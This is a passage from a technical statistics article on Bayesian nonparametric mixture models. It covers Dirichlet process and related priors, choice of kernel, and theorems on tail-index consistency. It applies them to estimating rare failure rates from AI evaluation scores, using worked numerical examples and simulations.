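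- the upper group: 10/1,001 × 0.0228, or 2.3 in 10,000;
- components not yet seen: 1/1,001 × 0.058, or 0.6 in 10,000.

They add up to 2.9 in 10,000, close to the true rate of 2.3 in 10,000. The analyst knows the upper group's centre only to within about 0.3 and estimates its weight from only ten scores, so the draws vary widely. This uncertainty puts the 95% credible bound at about 9 in 10,000, roughly a third of the pass/fail bound from 1,000 clean runs. The improvement comes from the ten near misses and the assumption that the kernel is normal.

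The bound should be computed with random weights. Escobar and West's formula for predicting the next score uses the average weights, nⱼ/(α + n) and α/(α + n), and replaces S*(u) with S₀(u). It gives the correct posterior mean, but percentiles of these averages leave out part of the uncertainty. In the example, the bound would be about 7 in 10,000 instead of 9.

The number of draws matters too. With 1,000 independent draws, only 50 lie above the 95th percentile, and successive draws from a Markov chain are usually similar. In an analysis of the speeds of 82 galaxies, Escobar and West discarded the first 2,000 passes and then saved every 150th until they had 10,000 draws.

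### Truncated and variational fits

A truncated fit limits the mixture to N components and gives the last one the rest of the stick. The expected remainder under the prior is (α/(α + 1))^(N−1). With α = 1 and ten components, this is 0.2%, which is too coarse for estimating a failure rate of one in 10,000. With fifty components, it falls to 2 × 10^−15.

Ishwaran and James also bound how much truncation can change the distribution of a whole data set of n scores, at about 4n × exp(−(N − 1)/α). For 100,000 scores, α = 5 and N = 150, the bound is 4.6 × 10^−8. For 1,000 scores and the same α, fifty components give a bound of 0.22, which is too large to be useful for a rare event. A total error of 0.0001 could lie entirely beyond the failure threshold, even if it looks negligible on a plot.

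Truncation is common because it makes the model finite and easy to program. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses a truncated Dirichlet process to combine several rankings of the options a language model chooses between. An analyst estimating a tail rate should check that some components remain empty in nearly every draw. If only one of ten components is empty, it has to represent every kind of run that did not appear in the test.

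Variational fits replace random sampling with optimization. The analyst chooses a simple family of distributions, often one that treats weights, assignments and kernel parameters as independent, and finds the member closest to the posterior. This is fast, but the approximation usually understates the posterior's spread, which credible bounds depend on. If a variational fit halved the uncertainty about the upper group's centre in the example, the 95th percentile of that group's kernel tail would fall from 6.9% to 4.1%. The optimization can also settle on one grouping of the scores and miss others that fit almost as well, such as one in which the highest score belongs to a separate failure mode.

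### A normal kernel against a Student t

The Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom is a bell-shaped curve whose tail falls off as x^(−3). After rescaling to mean 0 and variance 1, its tail beyond c is

(1/π) × (arctan(1/c) − c/(1 + c²)).

The table compares this with a standard normal. The last column shows how often 100 scores drawn from the t distribution would include none above the threshold.

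| Threshold, in standard deviations | Normal tail | Student t tail | Chance that 100 t scores show none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 × 10^−2 | 2.0 × 10^−2 | 13% |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^−3 | 6.9 × 10^−3 | 50% |
| 4 | 3.2 × 10^−5 | 3.1 × 10^−3 | 73% |
| 6 | 9.9 × 10^−10 | 9.5 × 10^−4 | 91% |
| 10 | 7.6 × 10^−24 | 2.1 × 10^−4 | 98% |

Beyond two standard deviations, the normal and t distributions have nearly equal tail probabilities, with the normal's slightly larger. Beyond six, the t distribution's is almost a million times as large. But 100 scores from the t distribution would still include none above six standard deviations 91% of the time, and 100 scores from the normal would almost always include none. Seeing no scores above six is therefore very weak evidence for the normal's smaller tail rate.

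If these two curves were the only candidates, the centre of the data would help to tell them apart, because the t distribution has 82% of its probability within one standard deviation of the mean, compared with 68% for the normal. But a mixture can combine them. A distribution that is 99% normal and 1% Student t has a tail beyond six of 9.5 in a million, about 10,000 times the normal tail. On average, only one score in 100 comes from the t part, and that score has a 98.6% chance of lying within three standard deviations of the mean, so with 100 scores this mixture would be hard to distinguish from a pure normal.

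The choice of kernel also affects the example with two groups of scores. The next table uses the average weights and changes only the kernel, keeping the same two components, their variances and α = 1.

| Failure threshold | Kernel | Main group | Upper group | Not yet seen | Tail rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Normal | 6 × 10^−16 | 2.3 × 10^−4 | 5.8 × 10^−5 | 2.9 × 10^−4 |
| 8 | Student t | 4.0 × 10^−4 | 2.0 × 10^−4 | 5.8 × 10^−5 | 6.6 × 10^−4 |
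| 12 | Normal | 2 × 10^−33 | 9.9 × 10^−12 | 9.3 × 10^−6 | 9.3 × 10^−6 |
| 12 | Student t | 1.2 × 10^−4 | 9.5 × 10^−6 | 9 × 10^−6 | 1.4 × 10^−4 |

At a threshold of 8, the choice of kernel barely changes the upper group's contribution, because the threshold is only two standard deviations from that group's centre. The t kernel still doubles the total, because it gives the 990 ordinary runs a long tail. At 12, the normal and t estimates differ by a factor of 15, and nearly all of the normal estimate comes from components that produced none of the test runs. The true rate at 12 is about one in 100 billion, so both estimates are far too high.

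The real difference is somewhat smaller than this comparison suggests, because the main group is normal and 990 scores are enough to show that a single t curve fits it poorly. A mixture would instead use several narrower t kernels. Halving a t kernel's width divides its far tail by about eight, which would lower the main group's contribution at 8 to about 5 in 100,000, still far more than under the normal kernel.

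Mixtures of normals can also adapt to heavy-tailed data. Escobar and West note that the model may fit a heavy-tailed cluster with two or more normal components. For example, a mixture with 90% of its weight on a standard deviation of 0.7 and 10% on 2.36 has a variance of 1 and a sharp peak like the t distribution's. The probability beyond six standard deviations is 5.6 × 10^−4 under the mixture and 9.5 × 10^−4 under the t. Beyond twenty, however, it is 1.3 × 10^−18 under the mixture and 2.6 × 10^−5 under the t. Adding more components of bounded width only moves the point at which the tail starts to fall too fast.

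### The prior on component widths

Letting the widths vary makes the model more flexible but requires another prior, on the widths. Its effect is clearest when a component holds a single score. One score gives almost no information about the component's width, so the prior largely determines how much an isolated near miss adds to the estimated failure rate. Suppose one run in 1,000 scored 98, failure begins at 99, and α = 1. The component holding that score contributes 1.6 in 10,000 to the failure rate if its standard deviation is 1, 3.7 in 10,000 if it is 3, and less than 10^−26 if it is 0.1.

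The prior on component widths also determines the tail of the components not yet seen. Escobar and West give the inverse of each component's variance a Gamma distribution with shape s/2, and give the component's centre a normal distribution with variance proportional to the component's own. Averaging the normal kernels over this base distribution produces a Student t with s degrees of freedom. Far enough into the tail, the posterior mean of the tail rate therefore follows a power law with index s, which the analyst chose, even though every kernel is normal.

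Suppose 1,000 scores lie in a few narrow components near 0, failure begins at 20, and this Student t has centre 0 and scale 2. The observed components contribute almost nothing beyond 20. The table gives the posterior mean of the tail rate for several values of s and α.

| s | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^−6 | 4.9 × 10^−6 | 9.8 × 10^−6 | 4.9 × 10^−5 |
| 4 | 1.4 × 10^−7 | 2.8 × 10^−7 | 5.6 × 10^−7 | 2.8 × 10^−6 |
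| 10 | 4.0 × 10^−10 | 7.9 × 10^−10 | 1.6 × 10^−9 | 7.9 × 10^−9 |

Moving s from 10 to 2 raises the estimate about 6,000-fold, even though none of the 1,000 scores is near the threshold. Escobar and West used s = 4 for their galaxy data and chose typical widths partly from the reported measurement error. An AI evaluator could similarly grade the same answers several times to measure the grader's noise. This would help set a minimum width for the components, but the evaluator still wouldn't know how widely the scores from an unknown failure mode might spread.

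### The effect of α

Along each row of the table, the estimate is nearly proportional to α, because the unseen components have a total weight of α/(α + n). Raising α from 0.5 to 2 multiplies the tail rate by four, but for s = 4 the absolute change is only about 4 in 10 million, too small to see on an ordinary plot. When Escobar and West made the same increase, the posterior for the number of components shifted markedly, but they could not detect any difference in the predicted distribution of speeds.

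Credible bounds are more sensitive to α than means are. If components are narrow and their centres are widely spread, an unseen component lies almost entirely above or almost entirely below the threshold. The unseen contribution then has approximately a Beta distribution with first parameter αS₀(u), as in a plain Dirichlet process. With α = 1 and S₀(u) = 0.00028, the 95% bound on this contribution falls far below its mean of 2.8 × 10^−7, almost to zero. The kernel lets nearby scores inform the estimate, but it does not prevent this when no component lies near the threshold.

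### Kernels for common scores

The kernel should suit the range of the score, and it also determines how quickly the tail rate falls as the threshold becomes more extreme. Three kernels cover many evaluations.

| Score | Kernel | Change in a component's tail when the threshold moves |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | Beta, with second parameter b | Falls by about 10^b when the distance to 1 shrinks tenfold |
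| Logit of a score between 0 and 1 | Normal | Falls by an ever larger factor each time that distance shrinks tenfold |
| Loss with no upper limit | Pareto-type, with tail index a | Falls by about 10^a when the threshold grows tenfold |

Beta kernels stay within the range from 0 to 1, which is why *Structural Under-Representation of Women in News* (2026) calls them the natural choice for proportions. The paper credits Kottas with an earlier Dirichlet process mixture of Beta kernels. Because there is no conjugate base distribution, the sampler updates each component's parameters with the Metropolis–Hastings method, which proposes a random change and accepts it with a probability that depends on how well the new values fit. The second Beta parameter, b, controls a component's shape near 1. A Beta(1, b) component puts 0.01^b of its probability above 0.99, which is 1% for b = 1, one in 10,000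 for b = 2 and one in a million for b = 3. If b is below 1, the density rises without limit as the score approaches 1. If a grader often awards exactly 0 or 1, the model needs separate probabilities for those scores, because a continuous kernel gives any single value a probability of zero.

A Beta kernel can also describe per-prompt failure probabilities, which the evaluator observes only through counts. If a prompt's failure probability follows Beta(a, b), the chance of y failures in m runs is

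C(m, y) × B(a + y, b + m − y) / B(a, b),

where C(m, y) is the number of ways to choose y runs out of m, and B is the beta function. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) adds up a fixed number of such components to model success rates in small AI evaluations, and fits them by maximum likelihood instead of using a Dirichlet process. The shape matters even when the mean is the same. Under both Beta(0.1, 9.9) and Beta(10, 990), the average failure probability is 1%, and the share of prompts with no failure in ten runs is 93% and 90% respectively. But under the first, about 2% of prompts fail more than one run in ten, while under the second practically none do.

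The logit of a score x is log(x/(1 − x)), which stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. Scores of 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 become 4.6, 6.9 and 9.2. The analyst can then use normal kernels, which have convenient conjugate base distributions. A component centred at a score of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5 on the logit scale puts a probability of 1.1 × 10^−3 above 0.99, 2.1 × 10^−6 above 0.999 and 4.1 × 10^−10 above 0.9999. The tail probability falls by a factor of about 500 and then about 5,000, whereas a Beta kernel's would fall by roughly the same factor each time. Scores of exactly 1 have infinite logits, and analysts who replace them with a number such as 0.999 affect the tail by choosing how extreme those runs look.

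For losses without an upper limit, such as the cost of an agent's mistakes, *Modelling heavy tail data with bayesian nonparametric mixtures* (Nieto-Barajas, 2026) proposes a Pareto-type kernel with separate parameters for location, shape, scale and tail index. A component has a finite mean only if its tail index exceeds 1, and a finite variance only if it exceeds 2. Nieto-Barajas fits the model with an extension of Algorithm 8. In an application to 1,383 accident insurance claims from Mexican motorways, the best-fitting version most often used 14 components. In the posterior, 18% of the tail indices were below 1, 72% were between 1 and 2, and 10% were above 2. For large enough losses, the components with the smallest indices dominate the tail rate, even if they contain few of the claims.

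The prior on the tail index also deserves attention. Nieto-Barajas uses a Gamma distribution with shape and rate both equal to 1/2, which gives each new component a 68% chance of having an index below 1 and so an infinite mean. With the kernel's shape parameter set to 1, a new component's average tail at x times its scale is

(1 + 2 log(1 + x))^(−1/2).

The probability that a claim from an unseen component exceeds x is 0.26 at x = 1,000 and still 0.19 at x = 1,000,000. With 1,383 claims and the paper's estimated concentration parameter of 1.75, unseen components add about 3.3 in 10,000 to the tail rate at the lower threshold and 2.4 in 10,000 at the higher one. An analyst with reason to expect finite average losses could restrict the tail index to values above 1, which would make this contribution fall much faster as the threshold rises.

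## Theorems on which tails a mixture can learn

With 1,000 scores, the choice of kernel and prior largely determines the estimated tail rate at a high threshold. With the usual mixtures, even unlimited data would not correct the error that a poor choice causes in the tail index, which describes how fast the tail falls off.

### The tail index and posterior consistency

The tail index of a score X is the limit, as x grows, of

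−log P(X > x) / log x.

If the tail is exactly x^(−2), this ratio is 2 at every x. A constant factor doesn't change the limit, but its effect fades slowly. For a tail of 10x^(−2), the ratio is 1.67 at x = 1,000 and 1.83 at x = 1,000,000. Normal and exponential tails fall faster than any power of x, so their index is infinite. A tail that falls as 1/log x has an index of zero.

Li, Lin and Dunson (2015), in *On Posterior Consistency of Tail Index for Bayesian Kernel Mixture Models*, asked when a Bayesian mixture learns this number. They call a posterior consistent for the tail index if, for any margin ε, the posterior probability that the index is off by ε or more goes to zero as the sample grows. (Some random distributions have no limiting ratio. For these, Li and colleagues use the lowest value that the ratio keeps returning to, which reflects the heaviest stretches of the tail.)

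Consistency requires a prior that allows different tail indices, because Bayes' rule only reweights the distributions that the prior allows. If all of them have a tail index of 3, the analyst will remain certain that the index is 3 regardless of how many runs they observe.

### Draws from a Dirichlet process

Doss and Sellke (1982), in *The Tails of Probabilities Chosen From A Dirichlet Prior*, proved the theorem mentioned earlier, that draws from a Dirichlet process have much thinner tails than the base distribution. Let p₀(x) be the base distribution's probability beyond x, and write t for αp₀(x). For any r above 1, the drawn distribution's tail eventually lies between

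exp(−r log|log t| / t) and exp(−1 / (t |log t|^r)).

Apart from the logarithmic factors, both limits behave like exp(−1/t). If the base distribution has the heavy tail 1/x and α is 1, then 1/t equals x, so the draws have nearly exponential tails.

A calculation at a single threshold makes this plausible. The probability that a draw puts beyond x has the Beta(αp₀, α(1 − p₀)) distribution derived earlier. When αp₀ is small, this variable lies below y with probability close to y^(αp₀). Setting that to one half gives a median of about

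2^(−1/(αp₀)).

The table shows the result for α = 1 and a base tail of 1/x.

| x | Base tail, and mean of the draws | Median of the draws |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.2 × 10^−3 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 8 × 10^−31 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 9 × 10^−302 |

The few draws that keep the mean equal to the base tail become rarer as x grows.

The same approximation shows that a draw's tail falls faster than any power law. The chance that a draw's tail at x exceeds x^(−k) is 1 − x^(−kαp₀(x)), or about kα × p₀(x) × log x when that product is small. With k = 2 and the same base distribution, the chance is 1.4% at x = 1,000 and about 3 in 100,000 at x = 1,000,000. The sum of these chances over x = 2, 4, 8 and so on is finite, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma a draw exceeds the power law at only finitely many of these points. This holds for every k, so the draw's tail index is infinite.

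The product p₀(x) × log x also shows how heavy a base distribution must be to avoid this. If p₀ falls faster than 1/log x, the product goes to zero and the draws have an infinite index. If p₀ falls more slowly, the product grows and the draws have an index of zero. The index could vary from draw to draw only if p₀ falls about as fast as 1/log x, so that squaring x halves the base tail. Analysts don't use such base distributions in practice.

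### Location-scale mixtures

A location-scale mixture adds up copies of one kernel with different centres and widths. Li and colleagues first studied finite mixtures with a prior that also covers the number of components, and proved that every distribution drawn from this prior has the kernel's tail index. For example, a Student t kernel with 3 degrees of freedom has a tail index of 3 whatever its centre and width, and so does a mixture of finitely many such kernels.

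Unlike a finite mixture, an infinite mixture has no upper limit on its component widths, so it can have a heavier tail than its kernel if very wide components have enough weight. Doss and Sellke's result implies that this doesn't happen in a Dirichlet process mixture with an ordinary base distribution, because the weights of the wide components shrink too quickly.

Li and colleagues made this precise with a formula for the index of a drawn mixture. It is the smallest of three indices:

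- that of the drawn distribution of centres;
- that of the drawn distribution of widths;
- that of the kernel.

For nearly all base distributions, each of the first two is either zero or infinite and has the same value for every draw. The mixture therefore has the same index as the kernel, or an index of zero if the base distribution is extremely heavy-tailed. Li and colleagues leave open the case of base distributions whose tails fall at about the rate 1/log x.

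Their result does cover the mixture of normals that Escobar and West used. The tails of its base distribution are far thinner than 1/log x, so every distribution drawn from the prior has an infinite tail index. Using a t kernel with 3 degrees of freedom instead of the normal kernel changes the index to 3 for every draw. A heavy-tailed kernel can be a more cautious choice, but its index still stays the same whatever the data.

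This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which the posterior mean of the tail rate followed a power law with index s even though every kernel was normal. Each draw's tail eventually falls faster than any power, but the mean averages over draws, and a few of them have very wide components where the threshold lies. The analyst chose s as well as the kernel, so neither the mean's index nor the kernel's is learned from the data.

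### Accurate densities with the wrong tail

Dirichlet process mixtures are well regarded because analysts usually judge them by how well they estimate the density. Li and colleagues cite an earlier theorem by Tokdar that the standard mixture of normals can recover a distribution whose tail index is between 0 and 1, and whose mean is therefore infinite. As the sample grows, the posterior converges to the correct probability for any fixed interval of scores, even though every distribution drawn from the posterior has an infinite tail index.

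Both results can hold because the far tail contains so little probability. Replacing the top millionth of a power-law distribution with a normal tail changes no event's probability by more than one in a million, but it makes the tail index infinite. *Heavy-Tailed Density Estimation* (Tokdar, Jiang and Cunningham, 2022) makes the general point that two densities can be arbitrarily close while their tails decay at entirely different rates.

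A total error of one in a million can be large compared with the rate of a rare failure. If the true failure rate is one in ten million, an estimate within that error could be as low as zero or as high as eleven times the true rate.

### Mixing over the tail index

Since a fixed kernel fixes the index, the natural remedy is to let the index vary. The simplest case uses Pareto kernels on scores of 1 or more. A component with index a has the tail x^(−a), and a mixture has the tail

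w₁x^(−a₁) + w₂x^(−a₂) + …

Far enough out, the components with the smallest indices dominate. The mixture's index is therefore the greatest lower bound of all the aⱼ.

An ordinary Dirichlet process mixture of these kernels still fails. It has infinitely many components, with indices drawn from the base distribution, so some indices come arbitrarily close to the lowest value that distribution allows. Every mixture drawn from the prior therefore has that lowest value as its tail index, such as 0.5 for a base distribution that starts at 0.5, or zero for a gamma distribution.

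Li and colleagues avoid this by treating the heaviest component separately:

1. Draw its index a₁ from a prior on the positive numbers, up to a cap.
2. Draw its weight w₁, which must be at least a certain minimum.
3. Fill the remaining probability with a Dirichlet process mixture of Pareto kernels, all with indices above a₁.

The mixture's tail index is then a₁, which has its own prior and can differ between draws. The posterior is provably consistent for the tail index under three conditions.

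The first requires the true distribution to be a mixture of Pareto tails with positive weights, made up of one leading power law and a remainder that decays at a faster power rate. The tail 1/(2x) + 1/(2x²) qualifies, but 2/x − 1/x² does not, because one of its weights is negative. The second tail's density rises from zero at x = 1 to a peak at x = 1.5 before it declines, while a mixture of Pareto kernels always has a declining density. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for risk scores with a separate hump of near misses. An evaluator could fit the model only to scores above a cut-off beyond the hump, but would then have fewer scores and would need to justify the cut-off.

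The second condition limits how many of the other components can have indices just above a₁. A component with index a₁ + 0.001 is almost impossible to tell from the leading component, because even at x = 1,000,000 the extra 0.001 in the exponent reduces its tail by only 1.4%. The base distribution for the gap above a₁ must therefore put little probability near zero. Ordinary gamma distributions meet this requirement.

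The third condition is that, as n grows, the cap must rise without limit and the minimum weight must fall to zero, both slowly. Li and colleagues give √(log n) and (log n)^(−1/3) as examples. With 1,000 runs, these formulas cap the index at 2.6 and require the heaviest component to hold at least 53% of the probability. With a million runs, the figures are 3.7 and 42%. A heavy-tailed failure mode that accounts for 1% of runs would meet the minimum only when n had more than 400,000 digits. The theorem still holds if the minimum is multiplied by a small constant, so an analyst could allow for rarer modes, but it doesn't determine which constant to use with 1,000 runs.

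The proof uses an estimator by Carpentier and Kim, which compares the shares of scores above two thresholds that differ by a factor of e (about 2.72). Under a power law with index a, the share above the lower threshold is e^a times the share above the higher one. If 50 scores exceed 7.4 and 10 exceed 20.1, the estimated index is log(50/10), or about 1.6. The estimator needs scores above both thresholds, and the true tail must be close to a power law there. Li and colleagues therefore also limit how slowly the distributions in the prior may approach their power laws.

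Tokdar and colleagues reach consistency without a mixture. They start from a generalized Pareto distribution, which has an explicit tail index, and multiply its density by a flexible correction. The correction can reshape the bulk, but it stays finite and positive at the extreme end, so it can't change the index. The index therefore has its own prior, as in the model of Li and colleagues, but here the bulk can have humps.

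They also proved how quickly the posterior converges to the true index. In the smoothest case, ignoring logarithmic factors, the error after n runs shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3) when the true index is 1, so halving it takes about 8 times as many runs. When the true index is 2, the error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/4), and halving it takes about 16 times as many. A lighter tail is harder to learn because fewer scores fall in it. A rough density also makes the tail harder to learn, because the bulk then carries less information about it.

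### Heavier-tailed alternatives to the Dirichlet process

Another remedy is to keep a thin-tailed kernel and replace the Dirichlet process. In *Heavy-Tailed NGG-Mixture Models*, Palacios Ramírez, de Carvalho and Gutiérrez (2024) studied normalized generalized gamma processes, a family of priors over distributions. A parameter D between 0 and 1 controls how much probability is left for spikes drawn late. The Dirichlet process is the case D = 0.

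The difference is easiest to see in the stable process, another member of the family. Its h-th break takes a fraction drawn from Beta(1 − D, hD), so later breaks tend to take smaller fractions. With D = 0.5, the expected length of stick left after k breaks is 1/(k + 1), which is about 1% after 100 breaks. For a Dirichlet process with α = 1, the expected length left after 100 breaks is 2^(−100), or about 8 × 10^−31.

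Palacios Ramírez and colleagues proved that, for any D above 0, a base distribution with tail index a₀ produces draws with tail index a₀/D. The draws' tails are thinner than the base distribution's but still follow a power law. With D = 0.5 and the base tail 1/x from the earlier table, a stable process has a median tail of about 0.012 at x = 10, 0.0001 at x = 100 and 10^−6 at x = 1,000. The Dirichlet process's median tail at x = 1,000 was 9 × 10^−302.

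If such a process generates the widths of a thin-tailed kernel, the mixture also has index a₀/D, under mild conditions on the kernel. When a₀ and D are fixed, the analyst has again chosen a single value for the index. Giving a₀ or D a prior lets the index vary, and Palacios Ramírez and colleagues note that it can then take any positive value. This partly answers a question that Li and colleagues left open, but it does not establish consistency, which requires the posterior to concentrate at the true index as well as the prior to allow it.

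D calls for caution because it also affects how many components the model uses. The expected number grows roughly as n^D, so ordinary scores that form many small clusters could raise the estimate of D and lower that of the tail index, even if they contained no information about extreme scores. Putting the prior on a₀ and fixing D would avoid this, though the data might then provide little information about a₀.

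*Heavy-Tailed Pitman-Yor Mixture Models* (Palacios Ramírez, de Carvalho and Gutiérrez Inostroza, 2022), an earlier version of the work, considered the Pitman–Yor process, whose h-th break takes a fraction drawn from Beta(1 − D, α + hD). It proved the result a₀/D only for α = 0, the stable process, and conjectured that the other cases might share the Dirichlet process's thin tails. The conjecture is probably wrong when D is above 0, because changing α for a fixed D reweights the draws by a positive factor, so a property that holds with probability one at α = 0 also holds at other values. Consistent with this, about 3% of the stick is still left on average after 100 breaks when D = 0.5 and α = 1.

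Palacios Ramírez and colleagues also proved that mixtures of Pareto-type kernels are heavy-tailed whatever the mixing process, a result that Nieto-Barajas repeats in support of his own model. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that a heavy kernel doesn't make the tail index learnable. Heavy kernels guarantee a finite index, but in these mixtures it equals the lowest value that the base distribution allows. Nieto-Barajas's gamma prior on the index reaches down to zero, so every draw from his model has an index of zero. If the prior were restricted to indices above 1, the analyst's choice of prior would still largely determine the index in advance.

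### Why a finite threshold matters

These theorems all describe the limit as the threshold goes to infinity, but an evaluator wants the failure rate at a particular threshold. A mixture with the wrong tail index can still estimate that rate well. In the earlier example with failure at 8, the choice of kernel barely changed the contribution of the near misses around 6, because they were close to the threshold.

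As more scores arrive, a mixture of normals can also add wider components and follow a power law further out. If the evaluator fixes the threshold and keeps adding runs, a consistent density estimate therefore converges to the correct tail rate, whatever the tail index of the draws.

This guarantee may require a very large sample. If the true failure rate is p, the share of failures among n runs has a relative standard error of about 1/√(np). Reducing this to 10% takes about 100 failures, and with that many the evaluator could estimate p by counting, without a mixture. A mixture is most useful when np is below 1, but consistency of the density does not guarantee a small relative error there.

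The effect of a wrong index depends on how far the threshold u is from the scores. Suppose the evaluator knows the tail rate at a lower threshold v, because many scores exceed it, and the tail beyond v follows a power law with index a. The tail rate at u is then the rate at v times (u/v)^(−a). If the assumed index is wrong by d, the estimate is wrong by a factor of (u/v)^d. With d = 1, this factor is 2 when u is twice v, which an evaluator might accept, but 100 when u is 100 times v.

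Even the correct index can describe the tail poorly at a finite threshold. Suppose 99.9% of losses follow a Pareto distribution with index 2 and 0.1% follow one with index 0.5.

| Threshold | From the index 2 component | From the index 0.5 component | Tail rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^−2 | 3.2 × 10^−4 | 1.0 × 10^−2 |
| 100 | 1.0 × 10^−4 | 1.0 × 10^−4 | 2.0 × 10^−4 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 × 10^−6 | 3.2 × 10^−5 | 3.3 × 10^−5 |
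| 10,000 | 1.0 × 10^−8 | 1.0 × 10^−5 | 1.0 × 10^−5 |

The mixture's tail index is 0.5. An evaluator who ignored the heavier component would underestimate the probability of a loss above 10 by only 3%, but would underestimate the probability of a loss above 10,000 by a factor of about 1,000. In 1,000 runs, the heavier component produces one loss on average and none 37% of the time, and a single loss would reveal little about its index.

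No method can avoid this problem when estimating the tail rate at a threshold beyond the highest score unless it restricts the tail's shape. For continuous scores, the chance that the next score exceeds all n earlier ones is 1/(n + 1) on average, because each of the n + 1 scores is equally likely to be the highest. But the evaluator wants the probability beyond the highest score in one particular sample. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no estimator can learn this probability to within a small relative error for every distribution. The proof takes an exponential distribution and shifts probability between neighbouring blocks of its tail, so that the evaluator cannot infer the rest of the tail from the scores seen so far.

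### Scores with an upper limit

Many graders give scores between 0 and 1, so the score distribution has no tail at infinity. None of these papers covers that case, so the following is an inference from their results. The transformation z = 1/(1 − x) turns a score x into a value that grows without limit as x approaches 1, so scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000.

Near 1, a Beta kernel with second parameter b has a tail proportional to (1 − x)^b, which is z^(−b) on the new scale, so b acts as a tail index. For a Beta(1, b) kernel the match is exact, because z has a Pareto distribution with index b. A mixture of Beta(1, b) kernels is therefore a mixture of Paretos on the z scale, and the consistency theorem of Li and colleagues applies if the analyst treats the component with the smallest b separately and the theorem's other conditions hold.

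An ordinary Dirichlet process mixture of Beta kernels should have the same problem as an ordinary mixture of Paretos. If the base distribution allows values of b down to zero, every draw contains components with b arbitrarily close to zero, so its index on the z scale is zero. If the base distribution allows all values above 1 but none below, every draw has an index of 1. In both cases, the prior determines how quickly the tail rate eventually falls as the threshold approaches 1. A single normal component on the logit scale has an infinite index because its tail falls faster than any power of z.

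The finite threshold helps more often here. If many scores exceed 0.95 and failure begins at 0.99, the threshold on the z scale rises from 20 to 100, and an error of 1 in the index changes the estimate by a factor of 5. If failure begins at 0.9999, the factor is 500. The evaluator should also check that the grader can distinguish scores this close to 1. A grader that gives only whole numbers from 0 to 100 provides no information about the tail between 0.99 and 1.

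## Simulations in which the true tail is known

In a simulation, the analyst chooses the true distribution, draws a limited sample from it and compares each model's estimate with the true value. The results show how mixtures behave with a few hundred or a few thousand scores, sample sizes at which limit theorems give little guidance.

### A heavy-tailed kernel

Nieto-Barajas tested his mixture on 500 draws from a known distribution. To generate a score from his kernel, the shifted gamma-gamma density, one draws a rate from a gamma distribution whose shape is the tail index, draws a value from a second gamma distribution with that rate, and adds a location shift. A rate close to zero can produce a very large value, which gives the kernel its power-law tail.

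The true distribution put 70% of its probability on a kernel starting at 0 with a tail index of 3, and 30% on a kernel starting at 5 with a tail index of 0.5. Nieto-Barajas fitted the mixture with three priors: a Dirichlet process, a normalized stable process, and the Poisson–Dirichlet process (another name for the Pitman–Yor process), which includes the other two as special cases.

| Prior | Predictive score | Most probable number of components | Posterior probability of that number |
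|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet | −1,462 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Poisson–Dirichlet | −1,524 | 2 | 0.56 |
| Normalized stable | −1,727 | 2 | 0.65 |

The predictive score is the sum of each draw's log density under the model fitted to the other draws, so higher is better. All three priors most often gave the correct number of components. With the Dirichlet process, the estimated locations and tail indices gathered around their true values, and the estimated tail beyond 20 was almost indistinguishable from the true one. Nieto-Barajas shows the tail only for this prior.

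The ranking needs some caution because the paper's formula for the predictive score averages the inverse of a density that includes the randomly drawn rate. The exact value of that average is infinite, so the computed scores may depend heavily on the sampler's particular draws. Two other measures of fit, AIC and BIC, give the same order, but neither specifically measures fit in the tail.

Scores beyond 20 are also not rare in this simulation, since they make up about 13% of the true distribution, or roughly 64 of the 500 draws. The tail rate falls to one in 500 only at a score of about 67,000. About 150 of the draws came from the heavy component. Even an analyst who knew which draws those were would estimate a one-in-a-million tail rate with a standard error of about a factor of 4.

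Far enough into the tail, the prior dominates the estimate. The estimated concentration parameter was 0.32, so unseen components have a weight of about 0.32/500. At a score of 100 million, the true tail rate is 5 in 100,000, but the unseen components alone add about 10 in 100,000 to the estimate.

In the real-data examples, the mixture fits better than a single kernel, but the true tail is unknown. For the 1,383 Mexican insurance claims, the predictive score was −2,578 with the Dirichlet process mixture and −4,930 with a single kernel. For the populations of 535 English towns and cities, the scores were much closer, at −2,306 and −2,342. Nieto-Barajas reports a 4.5% chance of a claim above 100,000 pesos and a 9.5% chance of a town above 100,000 people, but both thresholds are well within the range of the data.

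He also finds the single kernel's tail indices, 1.11 for claims and 1.07 for towns, consistent with the mixture's. But the difference matters for extreme values, because an index of 1.07 implies a finite mean, whereas 81% of the mixture's posterior for the towns' indices lies below 1, where the mean is infinite.

### A thin-tailed kernel

Palacios Ramírez and colleagues generated 100 data sets of 1,000 draws each from the Pareto distribution with tail 1/x. They compared three mixtures between the 95% and 99% quantiles, which are 20 and 100:

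- A stable process with a thin-tailed Erlang kernel (a gamma density with a whole-number shape) tracked the true tail closely.
- A Dirichlet process with the same kernel markedly underestimated it.
- A Dirichlet process with a Pareto kernel overestimated it.

The two Erlang mixtures fit the bulk of the distribution about equally well, so their fit to ordinary scores would not have shown which one estimated the tail better.

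The stable process ranked first here but last in Nieto-Barajas's comparison, probably because the kernels differ. The Erlang kernel has a thin tail, so it needs the very wide components that a stable process supplies, while Nieto-Barajas's kernel already has a power-law tail.

Palacios Ramírez and colleagues attribute the Pareto mixture's overestimate to its tail index of zero. At a score of 100, I think the more immediate cause is uncertainty about the index of the observed components. With α = 1 and a sample of 1,000, unseen components can add at most 0.001 to a true tail rate of 0.01. But if half the weight has an index of 0.8 and half has 1.2, the tail rate at 100 is 0.0145, even though the average index is correct. Only about ten of the 1,000 scores would be that high, too few to rule out this split.

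These comparisons use the average of 100 fits. An average can be close to the truth even when individual estimates are far from it, and the study does not report how often the credible intervals for the tail contained the true value.

### How often the limits hold

Choi, Pourmohamad and Sansó (2025) measured coverage directly in *Tolerance Intervals Using Dirichlet Processes*. An upper tolerance limit is a value that, with a stated probability, has at least a stated share of the population below it. They set both the probability and the share to 95%, so a limit below the failure threshold would support a claim that the tail rate is under 5%.

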